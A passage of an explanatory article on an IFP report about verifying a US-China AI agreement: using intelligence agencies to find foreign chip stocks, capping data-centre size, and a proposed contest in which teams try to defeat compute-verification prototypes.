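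### Intelligence as a stopgap

Inspectors and lists are available now, but devices that could show what a site computes are probably years away, so a government that wanted an agreement sooner would have to manage without them. In Recommendation 12 of its August 2026 report, IFP asks American intelligence agencies to prepare for this by developing their own ways to find large foreign stocks of chips and learn what those chips are doing. IFP compares this work to the agencies' tracking of nuclear material, which supports international inspectors.

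The recommendation makes sense with or without an agreement, since the same work would help Washington enforce export controls and notice surprises. Its first half is much more achievable than its second. Agencies can find chips with satellites, sales records and informants, but they would mostly have to break into a foreign company's networks to learn how it uses them, which is risky. IFP expects an early deal to rely heavily on these agencies to certify compliance, but their certification would satisfy only Americans. China would need its own agencies to certify US compliance, and IFP, which writes for the US government, makes no recommendation about that.

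An early agreement would therefore work better if it limited things that intelligence agencies can see. The two countries might start by capping the size of new data centres or the number of chips at each site, with a few challenge inspections, and add a limit on training runs once the devices were ready. But a cap on sites would restrict a lot of harmless business, and IFP warns that without better verification technology, an agreement to pace AI development could turn into a pause.

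To shorten the wait, IFP also wants a consortium of government and industry to build prototypes, and a contest in which teams try to break them. The teams would run real AI work on small clusters, make mock agreements with one another, and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated. The contest would produce the first realistic estimates of how often each device misses a violation and how often it raises a false alarm.
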